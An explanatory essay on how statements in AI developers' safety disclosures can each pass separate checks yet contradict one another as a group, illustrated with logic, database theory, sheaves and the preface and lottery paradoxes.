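# Claims in AI safety disclosures that hold up singly but contradict one another together

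## What it means for claims to pass one by one and fail together

Companies that build advanced AI models publish documents about the models' dangers, including test results, risk estimates, incident reports and policies on when to add safeguards. Regulators, journalists and outside researchers use these documents to hold the companies to their word, and a natural way to do so is to check the statements one at a time. But every statement can pass its own check even when the statements cannot all be true together.

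An invented example shows how. Suppose a developer has published three statements, each in a different document:

- The rule: every model with a High risk rating ships with safeguard S.
- The rating: model M has a High risk rating.
- The release: model M shipped without safeguard S.

Any two of these claims can be true together, so a careful reader could compare every pair and find nothing wrong. If M shipped with S, the rule and the rating can both be true. If M's rating was lower than High, the rule does not apply to it, so the rule and the release can both be true. If the company sometimes releases a High model without S, the rule is false, but the rating and the release can both be true. The three cannot all be true, because the rule and the rating together imply that M shipped with S, which contradicts the release.

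A claim is one statement that can be true or false, with its subject, date and conditions made explicit. Real documents rarely state claims this fully. "We apply S to High models" has to be rewritten as something like "since March the developer has applied S to every High model before public release" before anyone can say what would make it false. Promises need the same work, and their strength matters because a developer that says it "may" add S does not contradict itself by leaving S out. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how developers' safety policies change, ranks commitments by strength from "must" down to "may".

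A local check looks at one claim, or one pair of claims, at a time. According to *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), most automated fact-checking software works this way, comparing each claim with evidence or looking for pairs that clash. A claim can pass such a check and still be false. The rule, the rating and the release can't all be true, because together they contradict one another. The checker probably found the rule in the company's policy, the rating in a test report and the release in a product note. Each of these steps is reasonable, but one of them let a false claim through.

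A set of claims is jointly consistent if they can all be true at once. The Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions*, a textbook chapter, calls such sentences "jointly possible" and illustrates the opposite with a wild animal park. The park has at least four giraffes, exactly seven gorillas and no more than two Martians, and every giraffe in it is a Martian. Those four sentences cannot all be true. The gorilla sentence plays no part in the contradiction, which disappears if any one of the other three is removed.

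The three remaining claims form a minimal conflict, a group of claims that cannot all be true, though the rest could be if any one were dropped. The technical term, used by He and colleagues, is "minimal unsatisfiable subset". A minimal conflict gives an auditor a short list of sentences to check, which is more useful than knowing that several hundred pages of disclosures are inconsistent somewhere. The auditor still can't tell from the conflict alone which sentence is wrong, because dropping any of them would restore consistency. A minimal conflict also isn't necessarily the smallest one in the documents, which may contain one between two claims and another that needs five. Checking claims in pairs would miss the larger conflict, and logicians can construct conflicts of any size above two that no pairwise check will find.

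### Consistency, coherence and truth

Joint consistency is a weak requirement. A developer's claims that it tested M for help with chemical weapons and that its head office has a green door are consistent, though neither gives any reason to believe the other. Philosophers who write about coherence expect more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, A. C. Ewing required in 1934 that a coherent set be consistent and that each member follow logically from the rest. Hardly any real set of beliefs meets that standard. C. I. Lewis later asked only that the rest make each member more probable. In the encyclopedia's example, John was at the scene of a robbery, owns the right type of gun, and deposited a large sum the next day. None of these facts implies another, but each is more probable given the others. In 1985, Laurence BonJour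 listed five criteria for coherence, starting with logical consistency and including the number and strength of the connections between beliefs.

The everyday sense of "hanging together" is looser still. Statements can seem to belong together because they share a subject and a vocabulary. The rule, the rating and the release share both, and they read like a policy and its application. A set of statements can therefore look coherent to a casual reader and still be inconsistent. Statements can also be consistent simply because they have nothing to do with each other.

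Neither property is the same as truth. A developer that carefully made up all its test results could publish a consistent set of falsehoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more general worry, called the alternative systems objection. For any coherent system of beliefs, there are other conceivable systems that are equally coherent but incompatible with it, and they cannot all be right. If an auditor has read the claims correctly and finds a contradiction, at least one claim is false, though the rest may well be true. Finding no contradiction shows only that the claims could all be true.

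### Where developers make safety claims

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which added safeguards become necessary. Developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily in 2023, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and most focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Frameworks differ in how they define thresholds and in how often developers test. California and the European Union have since attached legal duties to them. Senior management approves these documents. Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the chief executive and a designated officer propose changes and the board approves them.

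Developers publish a system card with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. Some use the older term "model card", and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that the two overlap in practice. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cards have no standard structure, which makes them hard to compare. They also have to serve a wide audience, which *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) lists as the public, regulators, developers, researchers, journalists and future users. Sometimes readers need other documents to check a card's conclusions. Google DeepMind stated in a short card that its Gemini 3 Pro had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but it defined those levels and gave its assessment in a separate framework report, and explained the sources of its evaluation results in a methodology supplement.

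A risk report is a developer's published argument about the overall risk from its models. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months, whether or not a new model has come out. The company's subject experts draft the report, the chief executive and the designated officer approve it, and the public gets a redacted version. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) presents its case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend) as eight numbered claims with sub-claims, which makes them unusually easy to test as a set.

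A model specification (Anthropic calls its version a constitution) describes how a developer's models should behave. Most of its statements are about what ought to happen, so "the model should refuse this request" does not contradict "the model complied". The two conflict only if the developer also claims that the model behaves as the specification describes, so this is another case where it takes three claims to produce a contradiction.

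Incident reports describe particular failures for the people affected, officials and the press. Filings go to regulators and investors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) describes some of the filings made to regulators. California requires quarterly summaries of a developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, and the EU's code of practice asks for an account of how each model has been and will be used. Investors are a newer audience. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on November 19, 2026. A listed company also has to describe its risks to shareholders.

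### Authors, dates and audiences

With this many documents, we should expect some mismatches even from an honest company. The people who run the tests, the people who revise the policy and the people who answer regulators may each know their own text well without ever comparing it with the others. Zhu calls this structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger: in a specialised organisation, nobody in any one part sees everything the organisation is doing. This is a plausible but incomplete explanation of why a company's summary of its own policy changes would miss some of them. Zhu also found that developers left weakened commitments unmentioned more often than strengthened ones, which specialisation alone does not explain, though the study draws no conclusion about intent.

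The documents also differ in the dates they apply to. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. Its risk reports describe the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post, notes that the August 2026 report's coverage date, July 15, fell before the release of the model Opus 5. That report and Anthropic's statements about Opus 5 therefore describe different models.

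Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give the public high-level or redacted summaries and send the sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. There are good security reasons for this, but a redaction can remove the phrase that would have reconciled two public statements, or hide a claim that contradicts a public one, and an outsider cannot tell which has happened. The same term can also mean different things in documents for different audiences. Anthropic, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense in the policy and deals with the statutory definitions in separate compliance documents.

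### What is easily mistaken for a joint contradiction

The simplest case that can be mistaken for a contradiction between claims is a single false claim. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and six days later corrected one phrase in it from "a 1M token limit" to "an unlimited token budget". (Tokens are the chunks of text a model processes.) The original phrase was false on its own, and the error could be found without comparing it to another claim.

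Omissions also differ from contradictions, because leaving something out does not conflict with any published claim. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about security incidents, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, complained that the company had not fully answered some questions, such as which models and what period its review of 141,006 runs had covered. Such a gap may be a serious failing, but everything the company published could still be true. The letter also asked whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones. The question is shrewd because, if Anthropic said yes, a fourth incident discovered later would contradict its claim rather than just add new information.

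Policies and judgements also change. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" in February 2026 and "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. With their dates attached, both ratings can be accurate records of what the company thought, but the dates, or the fact that something changed, are often hard to find. Zhu compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and judged that a reader could not properly identify 64% of the material changes from the developer's own account of the revision, or 30% if changes the account only hinted at are excluded. Zhu also found nine files that developers had replaced with altered text under the same web address or version label, so two people could quote different texts under the same name and each think the other was misquoting. A change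 is a contradiction only when there is also, for example, a statement that nothing has changed, or a pair of incompatible rules that are both supposed to be in force on the same day.

The hardest apparent contradiction to rule out is one that disappears once the reader notices a scope qualifier, a word or phrase that limits a claim to some models, dates, settings or uses. Qualifiers often sit in footnotes. In May 2025, according to its log of policy versions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard, a set of protections against the theft of its models, no longer covered sophisticated insiders. A reader who missed the footnote would see a contradiction between "this model meets the standard" and "a sophisticated employee could steal it". The footnote resolves the contradiction, but it also shows that the standard covered less than it seemed to. METR's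 *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, an outside evaluator's assessment of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, has a similar footnote, which limits the claims in both the report and the review to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models and excludes the more recent Claude Mythos Preview.

Sometimes the missing qualifier is a definition. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either the rate at which AI systems improve or the productivity of the researchers, and version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic meant the rate of improvement. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic's disclosure that its staff had a fourfold average gain in productivity from using Mythos Preview. If the threshold concerned productivity, that gain would put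 the model well past it, so the definition, the reported gain and any statement that the model fell short could not all be correct. On the reading Anthropic says it intended, the gain does not settle whether the model met the threshold, since more productive researchers do not necessarily produce proportionally faster progress.

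## What can be proved about checking claims in pieces

Suppose a developer's documents contain three comparisons between its models A, B and C:

- B has the same safeguards as A.
- C has the same safeguards as B.
- C's safeguards differ from A's.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three, because if B matches A and C matches B, then C matches A. The rule, the rating and the release also conflicted only as a group. Here, though, every claim compares two models, so it is easy to build conflicts that involve more claims.

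### Loops of comparisons

He and colleagues give a construction that works at any size. In a simplified version, a single filter that is either on or off replaces the safeguards, and each release note states that a model's filter has the same setting as its predecessor's or the opposite one. In the notation of He and colleagues, zᵢ is the setting of model i (0 for off, 1 for on), and xᵢ is 1 if the note reports a change and 0 if it reports no change. Each note is a claim of the form zᵢ₊₁ = zᵢ ⊕ xᵢ, where ⊕ flips the setting if xᵢ is 1 and otherwise leaves it alone. One more claim states that the last model has the same setting as the first. Every reported change flips the setting, so it can return to its starting value only after an even number of changes. If the notes report an odd number, the claims contradict one another.

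Suppose each of eleven models has a setting that is either on or off. Ten release notes report whether the setting changed from one model to the next, and a summary states that model 11 has the same setting as model 1. If three notes report a change and the other seven report none, the eleven claims cannot all be true, because three changes would give model 11 the opposite setting from model 1. But any ten of the claims can be true together. Without the summary, a reader can assume the setting is on in model 1 and follow the notes to model 11. Without the note comparing models 5 and 6, for example, the reader can follow the notes from model 1 to model 5, then take model 11's setting from the summary and work backwards to model 6. The eleven claims are therefore a minimal conflict, and an auditor who checked every group of ten would find no contradiction.

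The example is also fragile. Misreading one note, anywhere in the loop, makes a consistent set inconsistent or hides a real contradiction.

Checking small groups of claims separately misses the contradiction in a parity chain, but following the whole loop finds it easily. Ghrist and Ghrist (2026), in *Impossible by Degrees*, prove that a set of same-or-opposite constraints has a solution exactly when every closed loop contains an even number of "opposite" constraints. In their example, two gears that mesh must turn in opposite directions, so a ring of six turns freely but a ring of five locks. Their proof also provides a procedure, which is to choose a direction for one gear and work outwards from gear to gear. If a solution exists, every route to a given gear leads to the same direction. An auditor could check a hundred release notes this way in a single pass.

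Outside evidence can contradict a set of release notes just as a summary can. Ghrist and Ghrist describe a grid of ambiguous wireframe cubes that a viewer can see as all facing forward or all facing backward. The grid is consistent until someone fixes two cubes to face opposite ways. Similarly, ten release notes with no summary cannot contradict one another, but they can contradict two outside tests that establish the first and last settings.

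Some conflicts have no such shortcut. He and colleagues also use a version with more than two possible values. Suppose a developer has four models and only three security levels, and its documents claim, for each of the six pairs of models, that the two have different levels. Any five of these claims can be true together, but all six cannot, because the four models would then need four levels. With dozens of models and claims about only some of the pairs, the auditor would face the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match, and no known method solves every case of that problem quickly.

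### Dividing the reading

Several hundred pages of disclosures are a lot for one reader, so an audit team will probably divide them. He and colleagues point out that when someone splits an inconsistent set of claims in two, either the first part contains a conflict, the second does, or both are consistent and the conflict depends on claims from each.

The rule, the rating and the release show how easily that last possibility arises. Suppose one reader checks the safety framework, which contains the rule, and a colleague checks the system card, which contains the rating and the release. Each document is consistent on its own, so both readers correctly report no contradiction, and the team lead wrongly concludes that the two documents are consistent with each other. Dividing the work this way would be fine for counting spelling mistakes, because the total is the sum of the counts from the two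 parts.

Choosing a better place to split the claims doesn't solve the problem in general. No matter how a team divides the eleven claims about the filter, each reader gets a consistent share. The readers need to exchange the content of the claims rather than a verdict on each share. If the framework's reader hands over the rule, the card's reader can see the conflict. The repair software that He and colleagues built uses the same idea, keeping one part of a set as background while it searches the other.

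### The cost of checking and of repair

Comparing every pair of claims takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n claims. He and colleagues give totals of 435 for 30 claims and 4,950 for 100. At two minutes each, the 4,950 comparisons would take a person 165 hours and could still miss a conflict that appears only when three claims are combined. Checking all groups of three among 100 claims takes 161,700 checks, which would catch the A, B and C loop but miss the eleven-claim one. Checking every possible group is infeasible because 100 claims form more than 10³⁰ groups.

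Anyone who can reliably judge whether a whole group of claims is consistent can find a conflict with few checks. Suppose exactly three of 100 claims form a conflict. A proof by He and colleagues shows that a searcher who picks groups and learns whether each is consistent needs at least 18 answers in the worst case. Each answer can at best halve the 161,700 possibilities, and seventeen halvings can still leave more than one. An existing search method comes fairly close to this minimum. The hard part is therefore judging large groups reliably, which an auditor reading ordinary prose usually can't do.

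Once the auditor has found the conflicts, they may want to know the fewest claims the developer could withdraw to remove them all. Every minimal conflict has to lose at least one claim, so the answer is the smallest group that includes at least one claim from each conflict, which computer scientists call a minimum hitting set. Finding it is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for every case would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. The number of minimal conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of claims, so even listing them may take too long, and choosing the smallest group is hard even with the full list.

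One shortcut is to withdraw the claim that appears in the most conflicts and repeat until none remain, but this can withdraw more claims than necessary. Suppose there are six conflicts. Claim P belongs to conflicts 1, 2 and 3, claim Q to conflicts 4, 5 and 6, and claim R to conflicts 2, 3, 4 and 5. Withdrawing R first leaves conflicts 1 and 6, which require withdrawing two more claims. Withdrawing only P and Q would have been enough. He and colleagues quote a guarantee that, with m conflicts, the shortcut never withdraws more than 1 + ln m times the minimum number of claims. That limit is 2.8 times the minimum for six conflicts and 5.6 times for a hundred.

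The hardness matters less to an auditor than it might seem, because a computer can try every option when there are only a handful of conflicts. He and colleagues also prove that, given the list of conflicts and a suitable map of how they overlap, the time needed for an exact answer grows exponentially only with how tangled the overlaps are, not with the number of claims.

The more serious problem is that the smallest repair may not be the correct one. Suppose a framework's rule conflicts with the releases of five models. Withdrawing the rule removes all five conflicts, but the company may have had the rule and broken it five times. He and colleagues suggest giving each claim a weight, so that the procedure is more likely to drop claims that are outdated or come from a less reliable source. That helps only if someone can set the weights fairly. An auditor would often do better to publish the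 conflicts and ask the developer which claims are wrong.

### When agreement on the overlaps is enough

Database researchers have identified exactly the situation in which checking in pieces comes with a guarantee. A database stores information in tables, and different tables often share columns. Two tables agree on their overlap if the same entries appear in the columns they share. A set of tables fits together if every table in it can be produced by dropping columns from a single large table that contains all the columns.

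The A, B and C loop fails this test in an instructive way. Suppose again that the safeguard is a filter, and list the settings that each comparison allows:

| A and B match | B and C match | C and A differ |
|---|---|---|
| A on, B on | B on, C on | C on, A off |
| A off, B off | B off, C off | C off, A on |

Any two of these tables share one model, and both list "on" and "off" as settings for that model, so they agree on it. But no combination of settings for A, B and C is consistent with all three tables. *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2021) uses an example with the same structure.

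*On the Desirability of Acyclic Database Schemes* (Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis, 1983) showed that whether such a failure is possible depends only on which columns the tables share. Tables that agree in pairs always fit together if the pattern of sharing is acyclic, but if it is cyclic, the tables can be filled in so that every pair agrees and yet they cannot all fit together. Slides by the computer scientist Jeffrey Ullman give a simple test, which repeatedly deletes any column that appears in only one table and any table whose columns all appear in another. The pattern is acyclic if only an empty table remains when no more deletions are possible. The pattern for the A, B and C tables is cyclic because nothing can be deleted, since every column appears in two tables and no table contains all the columns of another.

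To apply this to disclosures, treat each document as a table and each subject it describes as a column. Suppose a framework connects a model's risk rating to its safeguards, and a system card connects the rating to a test score. Those two documents overlap only on the rating and form a simple chain. Now add a risk report that connects the test score to the safeguards. It shares the score with the card and the safeguards with the framework, so the three documents form a cycle, and each pair could agree perfectly even if all three couldn't be true together. Comparing overlaps can't rule out a contradiction when there is a cycle, though the cycle itself isn't evidence of one.

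The theorem also suggests a remedy. If the developer publishes one table that lists every model's rating, score and safeguards, the pattern becomes acyclic, because each of the other documents covers only subjects that the table also covers. Outsiders then need only check that each document agrees with the table. If the developer redacts the table, the cycle comes back, even without any new claims. Database theory has a stricter notion, β-acyclicity, that rules out this weakness. According to Atserias and Kolaitis, in *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions*, a pattern is β-acyclic exactly when it stays acyclic after any of its tables are removed.

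In the theorem, two claims "agree" only if their entries in the overlap are the same, not merely compatible. The rule, the rating and the release therefore don't refute it, even though they contain no cycle and contradict one another. The rule allows three combinations for model M: High with S, not High with S, and not High without S. The rule and the rating are compatible, but the rule's entries for M's rating are High and not High, while the rating allows only High.

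An auditor can deal with this by striking out the rows that a neighbouring claim excludes. The rating excludes both rows that are not High, which leaves only High with S. The release excludes that row too, and having no rows left shows that the claims contradict one another. Each step involves only two claims, but the auditor carries the result into the next step, whereas a plain pairwise check starts afresh every time. Ullman reports that a fixed series of such steps is always enough if and only if the pattern is acyclic. In the A, B and C tables, the auditor can't strike anything out because every pair already agrees. Ullman gives another cyclic example in which striking out rows eventually empties all three tables, but the number of steps grows with the number of rows.

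### The Penrose triangle and the size of a mismatch

Sheaf theory is a more general mathematical way to describe pieces that may or may not fit together. Huntsman, Robinson and Huntsman (2024), in *Prospects for inconsistency detection using large language models and sheaves*, explain it with several copies of a picture, each cut up differently. The fragments are the local data. Restriction means looking at only part of a fragment, such as the strip where it overlaps another. Gluing means joining fragments whose overlapping strips match. An obstruction arises when any two neighbouring fragments could be made to match, but all of them cannot be made to match at once.

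The standard example is the Penrose triangle, a drawing of three straight beams that seem to meet at right angles and form a closed triangle. No solid object made of straight beams can do both. If you cover any corner, though, the rest of the drawing shows an object that could be built, just as the eleven claims about the filter became consistent when any one of them was removed.

In sheaf terms, the local data are readings of each corner as a solid joint at some distance from the viewer. A flat drawing doesn't fix that distance, so the viewer can imagine a corner nearer or farther away. Restriction picks out the beam that two corners share, and gluing means choosing distances at which the two readings of that beam match. Any two corners can be glued this way, but all three can't, because in each reading the next corner is farther away, and after a full circuit the first corner would have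 to be farther away than itself.

Roger Penrose gave a mathematical account of this in 1992, which Ghrist and Ghrist summarise. He writes each step around the loop as a ratio of distances and multiplies the ratios. The corners fit only if the product is 1. If, for illustration, each of the three steps put the next corner 10% farther away, the product would be 1.1 × 1.1 × 1.1, or about 1.33. That number is the obstruction. No single corner causes it, and moving the corners nearer or farther doesn't change it. The filter loop works the same way, except that what matters is whether the number of changes is odd or even. Yokoyama (2026) cautions in *Relative Obstructions and Spectral Diagnostics for Sheaves on Cell Complexes* that a loop the algebra detects in the structure is an obstruction only in relation to a specific question about what has to fit.

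Zadrozny and Garbayo (2018), in *A Sheaf Model of Contradictions and Disagreements*, applied this way of thinking to documents. They call documents contradictory if nothing satisfies them all, and say that they merely disagree if something does. In one of their examples, on breast cancer screening for women aged 50 to 74, one set of guidelines recommends a mammogram every year and another recommends one every two years. These contradict each other because no schedule satisfies both. A third set recommends yearly screening until 54, then screening every two years with the option of staying yearly. It merely disagrees with the first set, because a woman who is screened every year satisfies both. The same distinction applies to safety policies. "Test at least every three months" and "test at least every month" merely disagree, because a developer that tests monthly keeps both commitments.

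An auditor often wants to know how badly the pieces fail to fit, not only whether they do. The mathematician Michael Robinson proposed a measure of this called the consistency radius. *Assignments to sheaves of pseudometric spaces* (Robinson, 2018) defines it as the largest gap between what one piece implies about an overlap and the value recorded for that overlap. If everything fits, the radius is zero. An earlier paper, *Sheaves are the canonical datastructure for sensor integration* (2016), applied the measure to readings from several sensors in a search-and-rescue scenario.

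Suppose a system card reports that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, and a risk report gives the same figure as 92%. The consistency radius is 6 percentage points. Robinson proves that in any fully consistent set of values, at least one must differ from its published value by at least c/(1 + K), where c is the radius and K is the largest factor by which restriction can magnify a difference. Here restriction just copies a number, so K is 1 and the bound is 3 points. Changing both figures to 95% meets that bound exactly. Yokoyama describes the radius as the smallest change that would restore consistency, which is less precise than Robinson's result, because in this example the radius is 6 points but changing each figure by 3 is enough.

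Robinson also proves that small errors in the data produce only small changes in the radius, so it suits rounded or noisy figures better than a yes-or-no test, which would count 97.9% against 98% as a contradiction. But the radius requires a way to measure distance, which many safety claims lack. An auditor would have to decide how far "low" risk is from "very low". The radius also applies to definite values, which the A, B and C claims don't supply. An auditor could fill in settings for the three filters, and at least one comparison would fail whatever settings they chose. Changing both refusal rates to 95% would bring the radius to zero, but averaging two reports is a poor way to find the true rate.

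### Percentages that cannot all be right

Suppose a developer runs three monitors on the same set of transcripts. Each monitor is a program that labels a transcript as harmful or not harmful. The developer reports that every pair of monitors disagrees on 80% of the transcripts.

Each of those three figures is possible on its own, but they cannot all be true together. With only two answers available, at least two of the three monitors must give the same answer on any transcript. So at most two of the three pairs can disagree on it, and the three disagreement rates cannot add up to more than 200%. The reported rates add up to 240%. The highest rate that all three pairs could share is two-thirds, or about 67%, which would require the monitors to split two against one on every transcript.

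Two of the figures can be right if the third is wrong. Suppose monitors 1 and 2 disagree on 80% of transcripts, and so do monitors 2 and 3. Then monitor 2 disagrees with both of the others on at least 60% of transcripts, so monitors 1 and 3 agree on those. Monitors 1 and 3 can therefore disagree on at most 40% of transcripts.

Even if a developer published more detail, someone comparing tables two at a time might not find the contradiction. Suppose each of three monitors flags exactly half the transcripts. For each pair of monitors, the developer publishes a table showing that 10% of transcripts were flagged by both, 10% by neither, and 40% by each one alone. Each table is possible on its own, and any two agree on how often their shared monitor flags a transcript, but no set of transcripts could produce all three.

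All three figures could still be correct if the developer tested each pair of monitors on a different batch of transcripts. They could also be correct if the monitors were allowed to answer "unsure", because then all three could give different answers on the same transcript. An auditor who found the 240% total should check for both possibilities before calling the figures impossible.

In the nineteenth century, long before databases, the logician George Boole studied which frequencies can occur together. In 1962 the mathematician N. N. Vorob'ev found the condition under which probability tables that agree on their overlaps must come from a single overall distribution. His condition is equivalent to the acyclicity that Beeri and colleagues later studied, apparently without knowing of his work. In *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*, Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) derive both theorems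 from a more general one. To show that every cyclic pattern can fail, they adapt a construction published by G. S. Tseitin in 1968. It uses counts of odd and even numbers, much as the filter loop does. The three monitors form the smallest cyclic pattern, a triangle.

Atserias and Kolaitis (2023) prove in *Consistency of Relations over Monoids* that, whatever kind of values the tables contain, pairwise agreement is enough only if the pattern is acyclic. They also prove that for some unusual number systems, an acyclic pattern isn't enough. The guarantee for acyclic patterns does hold for ordinary counts and non-negative real numbers, which cover nearly everything in a system card.

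Counts are harder to check than lists of possibilities if the pattern is cyclic. Suppose a developer publishes one table of test failures by language and topic, another by topic and model, and a third by model and language. Atserias and Kolaitis (2021) explain that deciding whether one set of results could have produced all three tables is NP-complete, so no known method is quick in every case. A computer can still check small tables, and readers can catch some impossible figures by hand using simple limits like the 200% ceiling.

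### How often such conflicts occur

These theorems establish that conflicts of any size can exist, and that some patterns of documents rule out certain kinds of conflict. They do not show how many conflicts of three or more statements, if any, developers' published claims contain. Each theorem also starts from claims that are already precise, and turning a paragraph of a risk report into such claims requires judgement.

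Artificial test sets can't show how often safety disclosures contain conflicts among three or more claims, because their makers decide what goes into them. Somebody has to read the disclosures to find that out. He and colleagues built one such test set from VitaminC, a collection of factual claims based on edits to Wikipedia. Each group of 24 to 32 claims contains two to six planted contradictions, all between just two claims. The set is useful for comparing software, but a reader could find every contradiction in it by checking the claims in pairs.

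## What a contradiction shows about its author: the philosophical arguments

The contradiction among the rule, the rating and the release shows that at least one of them is false, but it does not show which one, or that anybody lied. To lie, a person must assert something they believe to be false, but a false sentence can also get into a document because someone copied last month's rating.

Other evidence can help show which claims are false. Suppose that, before noticing the conflict, an auditor thought the rule was 90% likely to be true, the rating 95% and the release 99%, and treated the three as independent. There was then about a 15% chance that at least one was false. The conflict makes that certain, which raises the probability that each claim is false by the same factor, to about 65% for the rule, 33% for the rating and 7% for the release. (These add up to more than 100% because more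 than one claim could be false.) Their ranking therefore comes entirely from the auditor's earlier reasons for doubt.

Blaming someone takes a different kind of evidence. Littlejohn (2024), in *Are There Counterexamples to the Consistency Principle?*, compares two ways of learning that Uncle Vic attacked a prison guard. In one, Aunt Agnes writes in a letter that she saw him do it. In the other, Vic was one of many prisoners in a yard, and all but one joined the attack. With enough prisoners, the second case makes Vic's guilt more probable than the letter does, but on the standard view only the letter makes it reasonable to blame him. A contradiction between documents is more like the prison yard, because it shows that somebody wrote something false without giving evidence against any particular author. To blame the person who wrote the rating, the auditor would need something like the letter,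 such as a message in which that person reported a different result.

### The preface paradox

Authors can have good reasons for contradicting themselves. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) quotes the preface to a mathematics textbook, in which R. L. Wilder thanked his colleagues for their advice and accepted responsibility for the errors that remained. An author like Wilder believes each statement in the book and also believes that at least one of them is false. Those beliefs can't all be true, but the admission is sensible, especially from someone whose earlier books needed corrections.

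Suppose a system card makes 300 claims, each 99% likely to be true independently of the others. The probability that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the developer should expect around three to be false. If the developer adds the sentence "at least one of these 300 claims is false", that sentence is 95% likely to be true. The card then contains 301 statements that are each at least 95% likely to be true but cannot all be true together.

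The 5% figure depends on the errors being independent. If all 300 claims came from one test run and were either all right or all wrong, the chance of an error-free card would be 99%. The claims in a real card are produced by the same staff using the same software and data, so their errors probably cluster to some extent.

The 300 claims could all be true together, and the set becomes inconsistent only when the developer adds a statement about the other statements. The resulting 301 form a minimal conflict, because any 300 of them could be true, but this doesn't help an auditor, who has no more reason to suspect one claim than another. The rule, the rating and the release conflict because of what they claim about model M, even without an admission of error. Every long document contains mistakes, but the developer can't use that as a defense here, because the auditor has found a mistake and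 knows that it is in one of three sentences.

The more claims a contradiction involves, the more confident its author can reasonably be in each one. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, uses a bound that goes back to George Boole. The chance that a group of claims contains a falsehood is never greater than the sum of the chances that each claim is false. If the claims contradict one another, the group is certain to contain a falsehood, so the individual chances must add up to at least 100%. With three claims, at least one must have at least a one-in-three chance of being false, so nobody can reasonably be 95% sure of each. That level of confidence in every claim is possible only if the contradiction involves at least 20 claims.

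### When inconsistency is tolerable

In 1961 the philosopher Henry Kyburg used a lottery to raise a similar problem. *Epistemic Paradoxes*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a version with 100 tickets and exactly one winner. Someone who believes anything that is at least 99% likely will believe, for each ticket, that it will lose, and will also believe that one will win. Kyburg responded by rejecting the principle that a person who rationally believes two things must also rationally believe their combination. On this view, it can be reasonable to hold a set of beliefs that is bound to contain a falsehood, but never to believe a single statement that is bound to be false.

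Peter Klein argued in 1985 that believing every member of a large inconsistent set can be rational and even praiseworthy, because it shows openness to new evidence. According to Littlejohn, Richard Foley holds that a belief is rational if it is rational to be sufficiently confident in it. On that view, the lottery beliefs are rational if "sufficiently confident" means anything less than certain.

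*Putting Logic in its Place* (Talbott, 2005), a review of David Christensen's book of the same name, describes Christensen's example of a historian who believes that every earlier book in his field contained errors, that two colleagues check facts more carefully than he does, and that even their new books will turn out to contain mistakes. If his beliefs had to be consistent and include all their logical consequences, he would have to believe that his own new book was free of errors. If a society then offered a large prize for any history book in which nobody found a mistake within a year, he would have to expect to win. It would make no sense for him to accept a good deal on a used car, because he could soon afford his dream car. Christensen concludes that logic restricts how confident people should be in their beliefs but doesn't require the beliefs themselves to be consistent.

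Talbott objects that Christensen's alternative has the same weakness. The alternative requires a person's degrees of confidence to follow the laws of probability, and psychologists have found that even people trained in statistics break those laws in simple cases. Anyone who knows this should expect their own degrees of confidence to be inconsistent too.

Another of Talbott's examples applies to auditing. After a colleague found an error in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Wiles produced a new one. He would have been irrational to be certain that the new proof was correct before other mathematicians had examined it. An auditor who derives a contradiction through a long chain of definitions and footnotes should be equally cautious, because each extra step is another place where the auditor could have made a mistake.

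Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to hold beliefs you know are inconsistent. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991), a doctoral dissertation, argues that people can rationally believe an inconsistent set of statements, but not one they know to be inconsistent. *Once you think you're wrong, you must be right* (2018) argues that rationality sometimes requires ordinary people to hold beliefs they recognise as inconsistent. Littlejohn also thinks holding such beliefs can be rational, and imagines a visitors' book in which each friend records an interesting fact, until the last one writes that an earlier entry is wrong. Refusing to believe the last entry would be dogmatic, doubting a few of the earlier ones would be arbitrary, and believing nothing in the book would be far too sceptical.

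I find the defence of tolerance convincing for the visitors' book, but it doesn't carry over to the rule, the rating and the release.

Finding the wrong entry in the visitors' book requires checking them all, whereas an auditor has only three sentences to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related objection to Kyburg. Philosophers have spent centuries on small sets of plausible claims that cannot all be true. If joint inconsistency were harmless, they could have believed every claim. Kyburg might answer that inconsistency is tolerable when spread over many claims but becomes intolerable as the set shrinks.

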